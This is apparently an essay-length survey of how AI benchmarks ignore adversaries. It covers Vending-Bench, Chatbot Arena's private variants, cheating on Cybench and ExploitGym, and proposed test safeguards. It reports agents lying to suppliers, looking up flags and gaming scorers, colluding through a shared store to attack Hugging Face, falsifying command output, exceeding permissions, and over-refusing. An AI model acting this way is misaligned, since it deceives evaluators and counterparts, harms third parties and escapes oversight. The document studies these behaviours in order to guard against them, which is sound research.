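| Rival breaks a price agreement | No rivals | In the Arena |
| Customer argues for a discount | Yes | No |
| Someone invents a rule, a vote or a board meeting | Yes | No |

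The simulation now has an adversary, the cheating supplier, but it is mostly different from the people who emptied the real machines. Simulated sales still depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. A cheating supplier tests whether the agent believes what it reads, and an agent that checks quotes might also check board minutes, but nobody has shown that the two skills go together. A supplier can also only overcharge for an order, whereas Barry got the entire stock for free with a single rule.

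The Arena is closer to a contest with adaptive attackers, since each agent can react to the others. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price, then immediately undercut them. Claude Opus 5 went on to break 11 agreements. The drawback is that a model's Arena result depends on which rivals it meets.

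### Scores up to November 2026

These are some of the main results, with the year-long run alone in the first column of figures and the average of four Arena games between three models in the second:

| Model | Alone | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
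| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The Arena figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 made about a quarter less money in the Arena than when operating alone, and Opus 5.5 made about an eighth less. Some of the drop must come from sharing customers with two other machines, which would cut sales even if all three agents were honest.

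Some agents cheated their simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Money gained by lying adds to the bank balance just as money from honest bargaining does, so part of the score may reflect how well an agent cheats. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, though, since Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie and it made more than either of them.

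Unlike Claudius, Fable 5.2 was too suspicious. It came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity and a reference price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. Its small orders didn't qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Still, a shopkeeper can lose money by suspecting everyone, much as an intrusion detector can become useless if it raises too many false alarms.

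### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

After Claude Opus 4.6 did well on Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026, Futurism set the score beside the newsroom fiasco and called the new model an apparent "major improvement". It may have been, but the model, the tools and the customers had all changed. Let $S$ be an agent's profit in the simulation, $L_h$ its profit in a real shop with honest customers, and $L_a$ its profit in the same shop when customers try to cheat it. Then

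$$S - L_a = (S - L_h) + (L_h - L_a)$$

The first bracket is the effect of moving from a simulation to real trade, and the second is the harm that cheating customers do. Anthropic's and the newsroom's trials give rough values for $L_a$, but nobody has measured $L_h$, because nobody ran the shop with only honest customers.

The gap between simulated and real trade could be large even without adversaries. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs let three models start 15 real online businesses with $1,000 each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Together they made 12 sales, according to the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mainly because it spent so little. Fraud isn't needed to explain these losses. However, three days is a very short time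 for a new company to find buyers, while a simulated vending machine has passers-by from the first morning.

To isolate the effect of customers' intentions, an experimenter would keep the model, instructions, tools, starting money, spending limits and trial length the same. One group of customers would shop normally, and another would earn a bonus for getting goods below cost. Each group would need several runs, since the same model in the same simulated shop could end with anything from $476 to several thousand dollars. Each run would also need new customers, because Anthropic's staff lost interest over time and the journalists improved with practice.

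The bonus should depend on a realistic threat model. Most people at an ordinary vending machine can't argue with it. The journalists had been invited to test this one, knew they were talking to an AI, and risked nothing by forging board papers. A thief might be more persistent if the shop held something worth stealing, but would also have to worry about the police.

The experimenter should also record the cause of each loss. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines, reviews similar tests and notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. A $500 loss could come from mispriced cubes, which calls for a better price check, or from a forged document, which calls for a way to verify who is giving the shop instructions.

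A language model could then play the customers in the same two groups, as one does in tau-bench. If the agents that lost the most to simulated cheaters also lost the most to real ones, developers could do most of their testing without giving away real merchandise.

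## Leaderboards that assume honest entrants

In the vending trials, customers cheated the agent and its owner lost money. Entrants can also cheat the benchmark through score gaming, which means raising a score without doing the intended task. A company that submits a model can do this and, now that agents have tools, so can the model itself.

Benchmark designers tend to overlook both kinds of adversary for the same reason. They usually picture an agent trying to do the task in surroundings that neither help nor hinder it, and they write a scoring program that checks the result, such as a string of text or a row in a database. This check is good evidence of ability only if the right result is hard to get without doing the task. Designers who overlook the risk of someone planting false text on a web page may also overlook the chance that the agent could find the answer on one.

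The two omissions cause different errors, though. A spam filter that caught 95 of 100 ordinary spam messages really did catch them, even if a determined spammer could get past it. Its score is accurate for benign conditions. Score gaming makes a score wrong even for those conditions:

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{share solved as intended} + \text{share passed by cheating}$$

A buyer who will never face an attacker can ignore the first kind of error, but not the second.

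DARPA's speech tests guarded against dishonest developers, but the rules only had to cover what people did, because a speech recogniser in 1987 could not search for the transcripts itself.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, has no fixed test items. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple win rate would favour models that had met weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

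$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

The site finds the strengths that best fit the votes and rescales them so that a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. The method can compare models that were never matched against each other by using opponents they have in common. But it assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of its performance.

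Visitors bring new prompts every day, so a developer can't memorise the answers. But some developers had an advantage because they could choose which scores the public saw.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that the site let certain developers test unnamed variants of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

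Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. If $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ are the measured strengths of $N$ equally good variants, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k] \quad \text{for every } k$$

If a developer entered 27 identical models and each score had a 95% margin of error of about ±21 points, the highest score would on average be roughly 20 points too high.

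Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The first gap can only be luck. The second may partly reflect a real difference, and choosing the better of two models is a normal part of development. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses, such as trying out unfinished models without revealing whose they are. But a competitor with one entry has only one chance at a lucky score, and readers couldn't tell how many chances each competitor had. There was also no guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

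More entries also meant more data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received about 30% between them. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. A developer could therefore gain a lot by training for the Arena, though the experiment doesn't show that any company did so.

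Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome. They work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought one of those models was appearing too rarely. The test with identical copies is still convincing, because anyone allowed to enter the same model twice could repeat it. The researchers think some of the problems may have built up gradually, as the organisers made concessions to large developers. They want the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three of these variants at a time.

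### Agents that look up the answer

An agent can game a score without its developer knowing. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string, called a flag. The scoring program checks only whether the flag is right. The puzzles come from past competitions, so solutions are online, and the agents had web access.

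The team, from the security company Dreadnode, ran every model on every puzzle under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked each transcript, and a person settled the cases they couldn't. Looking up the puzzle's solution or searching the test environment for the flag counted as cheating, but reading about a general technique did not.

| Instructions about cheating | Runs with attempted cheating | Passed | Passed without cheating |
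|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means automatic failure, with a list of banned actions | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The middle row leaves out one model, which gave up on most of its tasks without trying. With no instructions about cheating, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating.

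Kouremetis and colleagues treat the clean passes as the measure of real ability, which makes the raw score about 15 points too high. Their later results suggest a smaller error, because a model that looks up a solution might have solved the puzzle anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles when it had no instructions about cheating, 11 of them by cheating. When told to solve them legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating, so its first score was about right despite the cheating. Across all the models, the clean pass rate was about 35% under either instruction, so the raw 41.5% probably overstated ability by 6 or 7 points. Results for single models are less certain, because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, and chance alone can make two runs of the same model differ by about four puzzles.

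It is also debatable whether the agents in the first row were cheating. Nobody had told them not to search the web, and a person asked to find a flag might well use a search engine if given one. But either way, a reader who takes the pass rate as a measure of hacking skill would be misled.

The warnings also changed how agents cheated. Under the strictest warning, web lookups fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to find the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating.

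### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

Two earlier audits had found far less cheating on Cybench. In 2025, NIST found it in about 0.3% of logs, and in 2026, Stein, Brown and others found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

The figures differ partly because the audits use different denominators. The 3.4% is a share of successful runs, and the comparable Dreadnode figure is 37.1%. NIST's 0.3% is a share of all logs, and the comparable Dreadnode figure is about 15% if only successful cheating counts, or 33% if failed attempts are included.

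The audits also defined cheating differently. Stein and others counted a web search only if the agent obtained a solution, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, so some of the 78 passes they classed as cheating may not have depended on the search. Finally, Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that other tests already discouraged cheating by default, whereas their own first condition did nothing to prevent it.

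*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports the last explanation. It covers hacking tests with stated rules and a defined scope. All five models tried to cheat, and The Decoder reports that they did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These rates are close to the Dreadnode results for agents told not to cheat. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

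Asking the models would not have worked, because when AISI did so, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and it says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. Few others seem to check for cheating. Four of the seven developers in the Dreadnode study publish evaluations of hacking ability, and none of them reports checking those evaluations for it.

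NIST connects the problem to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for results. If a training task has a loophole, the model can learn to use it, and may then look for loopholes in a test.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents trying to pass a benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a flag.

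*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be used to break in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

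Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents had a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the flags alone would have been enough. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

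This makes stricter scoring look riskier than it would in theory. Checking the method as well as the answer is a sensible way to stop score gaming and would have been a good rule here. But agents that expected such a check, and could reach things outside their own task, turned to more damaging ways of cheating. In the Dreadnode study, warnings against cheating had a similar but much milder effect.

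Impossible tasks made the problem worse, because an agent can pass one only by cheating. AISI had a similar case after it set up a task wrongly. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test system, which set off a security alert. Deliberately impossible tasks can still be useful, because any pass proves that the agent took a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark built this way, on which stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

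METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between July 7 and 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says it disclosed any other removal that was important to the conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI's report covers a longer period. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

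### A leaderboard for cheating

By December 2026 there was a public ranking of how often agents cheat. Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection competitions, publishes it as part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and 20 models have one. These are some of the results, including three that come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

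| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models differ far too much in how often they cheat for this to be ignored when comparing two models' scores on a test with loopholes. The differences also suggest that developers can reduce cheating. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and AISI attributes the differences largely to training.

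Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. That harms the user's colleagues more than it misleads anyone about a score, so the cheating rates can't serve as a correction factor for another benchmark.

A low rate may also depend on how the tester words the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of the table, was told that a test would measure "your ability" to play chess. It used a chess program in all 20 games and didn't mention this in its final reports. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as limited to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample,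 but as Hoang argues, a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so testers should state a rule before they call something cheating.

### Securing the test itself

Clear rules help only if the agent follows them, and a tester can't count on that. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark for hacking agents can be attacked like any other system and needs to be secured like one. They distinguish inner protections, which rely on the agent's training to make it behave, from outer protections, which restrict what it can reach. They write that current benchmarks depend almost entirely on inner protections, even though these benchmarks test for skill at getting around restrictions.

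Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the thing the agent is supposed to attack. If the task is to find a flaw in a well-checked encryption library, and the test runs on an average Linux computer, breaking out of the test may be easier than finding the flaw. Many test environments aren't secure enough. Kouremetis and colleagues describe BenchJack, an audit of ten well-known agent benchmarks that found ways to get near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task.

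**Isolation** means keeping the answers and the scorer where the agent can't access them, and cutting off anything else it doesn't need. Removing internet access would have prevented most of the cheating in the Dreadnode study, where 161 of the 167 cases without a warning involved a web search. It can't stop a model from recalling a solution it saw in training, and it rules out tasks that need the web.

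Testers also need to isolate agents from each other, as the messages on OpenAI's software store showed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of contact in experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that had seen no one else's work, 33% cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A tester who catches one cheat must therefore also keep other agents from seeing it.

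**Planted markers**, or canaries, are random values hidden in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the agent has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and the tester can throw out the score. Markers would catch an agent that copied a stored answer along with its marker, but not one that read the answer and left the marker out, or that found a solution on a website without markers. The ExploitGym agents worked hard to hide how they had obtained their flags, so a cheating agent might well omit the marker.

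*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) goes further and plants whole loopholes in a set of computer tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one, even if the agent never repeats a secret value. This measures how readily an agent uses the planted loopholes, but a tester still has to examine what the agent did to find any others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, while extra hidden tests of the finished program added little.

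A judge reviewing an agent's run needs an accurate record of what the agent did. METR found that agents had falsified the displayed output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though the trials were small. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest recording an agent's actions with software that runs outside the agent's environment.

**A cheating budget** is a sum, say $10,000 worth of computing, that testers give an agent to try to break the benchmark before anyone relies on its scores. If the agent fails, and honest agents can finish the tasks for less than that sum, a high score is more likely to reflect ability. This is the only one of the three proposals that tests for loopholes the designer hasn't thought of, including faults in the scorer. The result depends on the attacking agent's skill, as with the programs trained to beat KataGo, and testers would have to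 repeat the attack whenever a stronger model appeared.

The budget should also cover the total that the entrants could spend together. According to METR, the agents in the ExploitGym runs reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. If 1,200 agents each have $100 of computing, they have $120,000 together, so a test that withstood one agent with $10,000 might not withstand the group.

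None of these measures would have caught Meta's 27 private variants, because the organisers had allowed private testing and the votes for each variant were genuine. To interpret the published score, a reader would have needed to know how many other scores Meta had seen first.

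## Incentives: why builders, authors and companies leave the attacker out

Meta tested 27 variants in private because a high leaderboard rank was valuable and the rules allowed it. Leaving an attacker out of a benchmark doesn't break any rules either. The people who fund a test, build it, publish results on it or use it to choose a product have different aims, but for most of them an attacker would have been a nuisance.

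| Test | Who set it up | What they wanted to learn | Who added attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's intrusion detection tests | A military funder and its laboratory | Which research methods catch break-ins | The same laboratory, in recordings |
| NIST's face and voice tests | A government standards institute | How well algorithms tell people apart | NIST for faces, other researchers for voices |
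| ImageNet | University researchers | Which methods recognise objects best | Other researchers, on a separate leaderboard |
| SQuAD and GLUE | Mostly university researchers | How well programs understand text | Other researchers, in separate test sets |
| GAIA, tau-bench and OSWorld | Universities and AI companies | Whether agents can finish useful tasks | Security researchers and a security company |
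| Vending-Bench | A start-up | Whether agents stay sensible for months | The start-up, as cheating suppliers |

DARPA, NIST and Andon Labs added attackers to their own tests, and each had a practical reason to. DARPA was paying for detectors to protect military networks, NIST wanted to inform people who might buy face recognition, and Andon Labs ran real vending machines that customers had cheated. The organisers of ImageNet and GLUE had no customers whom an attacker could steal from. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and ASVspoof is a partial exception because it grew out of an academic conference.

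### Funders who wanted a number

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace how benchmarks displaced other ways of judging AI research. They read archives, analysed about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, and interviewed 45 people, including DARPA and NIST officials who had introduced benchmarking. In most sciences, they argue, researchers decide slowly what a result is worth, weighing its accuracy against its simplicity, cost and power to explain, a process they call organic evaluation. Formal evaluation, as in a clinical trial, gives a quick answer based on one or a few measures.

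Until the mid-1980s, DARPA gave leading AI researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. DARPA's managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of the managers. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, managers judged progress partly from speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

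In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition that would show immediately what the money had bought. The most accurate system would win the grant, and everyone would share their methods. The first round was Wayne's speech tests of 1987. DARPA chose the problem, divided it into tasks it could measure, and set the metric. Everyone knew that counting correct words was crude, because a missed "not" was penalized no more than a missed "the". But the metric settled an argument that had gone on for years. BBN's statistical system narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's hand-written rules in 1987, and the statistical approach won easily the next year.

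Including an attacker would have made benchmark scores less useful to DARPA. A manager who doesn't want to rely on judging confident speakers wants a score that nobody can dispute, but a score under attack depends on the attacker's skill. A decade later, DARPA again wanted a single metric, this time for intrusion detectors. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the agency had the authority and money to make its format the norm in AI research, so researchers with different problems ended up using a test designed for a funder.

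### What gets a paper accepted

Koch and Peterson report that a top benchmark score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine learning conferences. Other measures became rarer. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data, but accuracy tables largely replaced those plots. The safest way to publish was then to slightly improve the best current system. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the gains from adding data and computing power might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed."

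Koch and Peterson's count of papers fits this account, since work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013 while work on rival methods stayed flat. But neural networks also gained most from faster chips and larger datasets, so the count can't show how much of the change was due to benchmarks. Koch and Peterson worry mainly about the loss of theory, explainability and efficiency. Accuracy tables don't report resistance to attack either, so authors had the same reason to neglect it.

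Reviewers seem to add to the pressure in some fields. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best models. One interviewee described reviewers asking why a paper hadn't used a larger model, which the researcher couldn't afford to run. The two interviewees in human-computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Eight interviews, five of them with doctoral students, are too few to show how common the pressure is. But an author who expects reviewers to ask for a comparison with the top model, and doesn't expect them to ask about attacks, has good reason to spend a spare week on the comparison.

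The gains that reviewers reward may not be real. *Position* (2026), which criticizes this culture, notes that random variation between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

### New tests that few people use

Unlike entrants, benchmark builders aren't harmed by low scores. They mainly need other researchers to use their test, and a test that every program passes soon stops being useful, as happened with GLUE.

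Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how hard that is. They took 133 research tasks, such as face recognition and image generation, from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers, and counted which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a task has $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

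$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The first fraction corrects for small samples. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, the same as a task with four datasets where researchers used one 70 times and the other three 10 times each. After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 in five years, though by less in language processing.

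Researchers were still making new datasets. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task, but papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses that could be traced to an institution.

Some concentration is healthy, as Koch and colleagues say, because results on shared data are easy to compare and large datasets are expensive to make. Their figures aren't about attacks, but they help explain why publishing an adversarial test so rarely changes what a field reports. The new test joins a long list of datasets that few people use, while reviewers keep asking for results on the familiar one. Adding an attack score to a dataset that everyone already uses would probably work better, and a dozen institutions are well placed to do this.

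### Security papers with the same gap

Security research should be the exception, since its peer reviewers spend their careers thinking about attackers. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examines 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. The papers applied machine learning to problems such as malware and intrusion detection. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common flaws, then discussed it with a third, who could settle disagreements. Before those discussions, the first two reviewers' agreement scored 0.832 on a measure where anything above 0.8 counts as reliable.

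A shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), gives the exact shares. In 14 of the 30 papers (47%), the researchers tested their system only in the laboratory and didn't discuss the practical limits of doing so. In five (17%), they used an unsuitable threat model, meaning here that they didn't consider attacks on the learning system itself. Both shares rise above 50% if papers that partly dealt with the problem are included. Every paper had at least three of the ten flaws.

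A laboratory test can include a strong attacker, so the 47% doesn't measure how many papers left the attacker out. The 30 papers also aren't a random sample, because Arp and colleagues chose them to represent a range of topics. Still, even by the lower figure, one in six of these papers proposed a learning system for a security problem without addressing how someone might attack it.

One of their experiments shows how convenient test data can hide a detector's weakness. They trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught about 96% of the malicious apps, but only about 85% when those also came from Google's store. The address play.google.com had been one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. An attacker might have got malware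 past it by adding that address.

Arp and colleagues also sent their findings to the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that laboratory-only testing was common in the field, and most agreed that researchers weren't aware enough of the ten flaws. Lack of awareness may therefore be part of the explanation. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, still recommends reading the list of flaws before designing an experiment.

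### Counting attackers on launch pages

Companies choose which results to show customers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first among current models and GPT-6.2 Astra second, so their makers' pages are a reasonable place to look for examples.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of results on 14 benchmarks, covering work such as coding, scientific research and operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its previous flagship, names ten benchmarks in its opening sections. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) names six that OpenAI put forward for the newer GPT-6.2 models.

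| Launch material | Benchmarks named | Tests of the model's hacking skill | Tests where someone attacks the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The rows cover 24 different benchmarks, some of which appear more than once. The companies don't present any of them as a test of how the model copes with an attacker. Three are about hacking, but in those the model looks for or exploits flaws in someone else's software.

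Buyers who turn to independent rankings get similar information. Artificial Analysis's main points about the GPT-6.2 launch cover overall score, cost, science, factual knowledge, 3D design and robotics.

There is little evidence that buyers want benchmarks to test models under attack. The closest evidence comes from Sadeghi and colleagues, who interviewed eight people choosing models for their own research. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use, but only researchers in systems and privacy asked for scores on resistance to attack. The study's main finding is that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. That looks overstated, because five had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and the study's own tally records this attitude in only six people. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. If those colleagues have tried a model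 only on ordinary work, their advice won't cover how it performs under attack either.

### Do companies leave attackers out to protect their scores?

Companies may leave attackers out partly because attackers lower scores, but wanting to look better can't be the whole reason, since companies do publish low scores. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on one coding benchmark and 41.3% on a test of paid remote work, though every other model in the table scored lower on both. The table also includes a test of business tasks on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Fable 5.2.

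Companies care more about beating their rivals than about the score itself. A company whose model resists attacks better than its rivals' should want to publish the comparison. Its closest rival would then have a reason to publish too, since customers might assume the worst about a company that didn't. Anthropic seemed to have such a lead after the late-2025 Gray Swan competition, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack. But Fable 5.2's table has no attack result. Perhaps the company had no recent figures for its rivals, or it saw little benefit in telling customers that some attacks still work. Commercial motives also can't explain the omission in ImageNet or GLUE, whose organisers weren't selling a model.

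Vulnerability to attack doesn't lower a model's score on a benchmark without attackers, but adding a defence can. An ImageNet entrant who used an attack-resistant network, for example, would have lost accuracy for no reward.

Language models have the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards against misuse led an earlier model, Fable 5, to refuse 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where another Claude model answered the refused questions in its place, but much lower where testers counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately. The effect was sometimes small, and on one set of tests the overall score fell only from 75.14% to about 74%. These safeguards protect the public from a model's users, while a defence against prompt injection protects the user. A benchmark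 with no attackers and no misuse can show how much either kind of protection lowers a model's score, but not how much harm it prevents.

Competitors notice these details. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work and added that Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

### Do the attack tests exist under another heading?

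For current AI models, companies largely do run attack tests and publish the results as safety research. In the safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch page for the newer models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on safety and alignment after those on professional work, computer use and code. Anthropic separates safety from capabilities in a similar way.

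A customer who looks under "safety" may still not find the test they need. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes threat modelling for biological and chemical risks, where the danger is that someone might use the model to hurt others. But a firm whose agent reads email from strangers needs to know whether a stranger could turn the agent against the firm.

The explanation also fails in some earlier cases. Lincoln Laboratory had no separate report on evasion in 1999, because it had left extensive experiments for later. The five papers that Arp and colleagues marked down for their threat models were already security papers, so the missing tests had no more suitable place to appear. Even where attack results exist under another heading, someone decided to put them there.

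OpenAI did, however, put one safety result near the top of the GPT-6 Astra page. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers get, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Nobody attacks the model in this test, but the placement of the result suggests that a company will put a safety result next to its capability scores when a public failure has made people ask and the new figure is good.

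### The case for a division of labour

Leaving the attacker out may also be right. On this view, a capability test should show what a system can do at its best, and other people should test what happens when someone interferes. The argument is strongest when the ability itself might be dangerous. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break into a power station's computers. If someone misled the model with false documents during the test, it might score low, and officials might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

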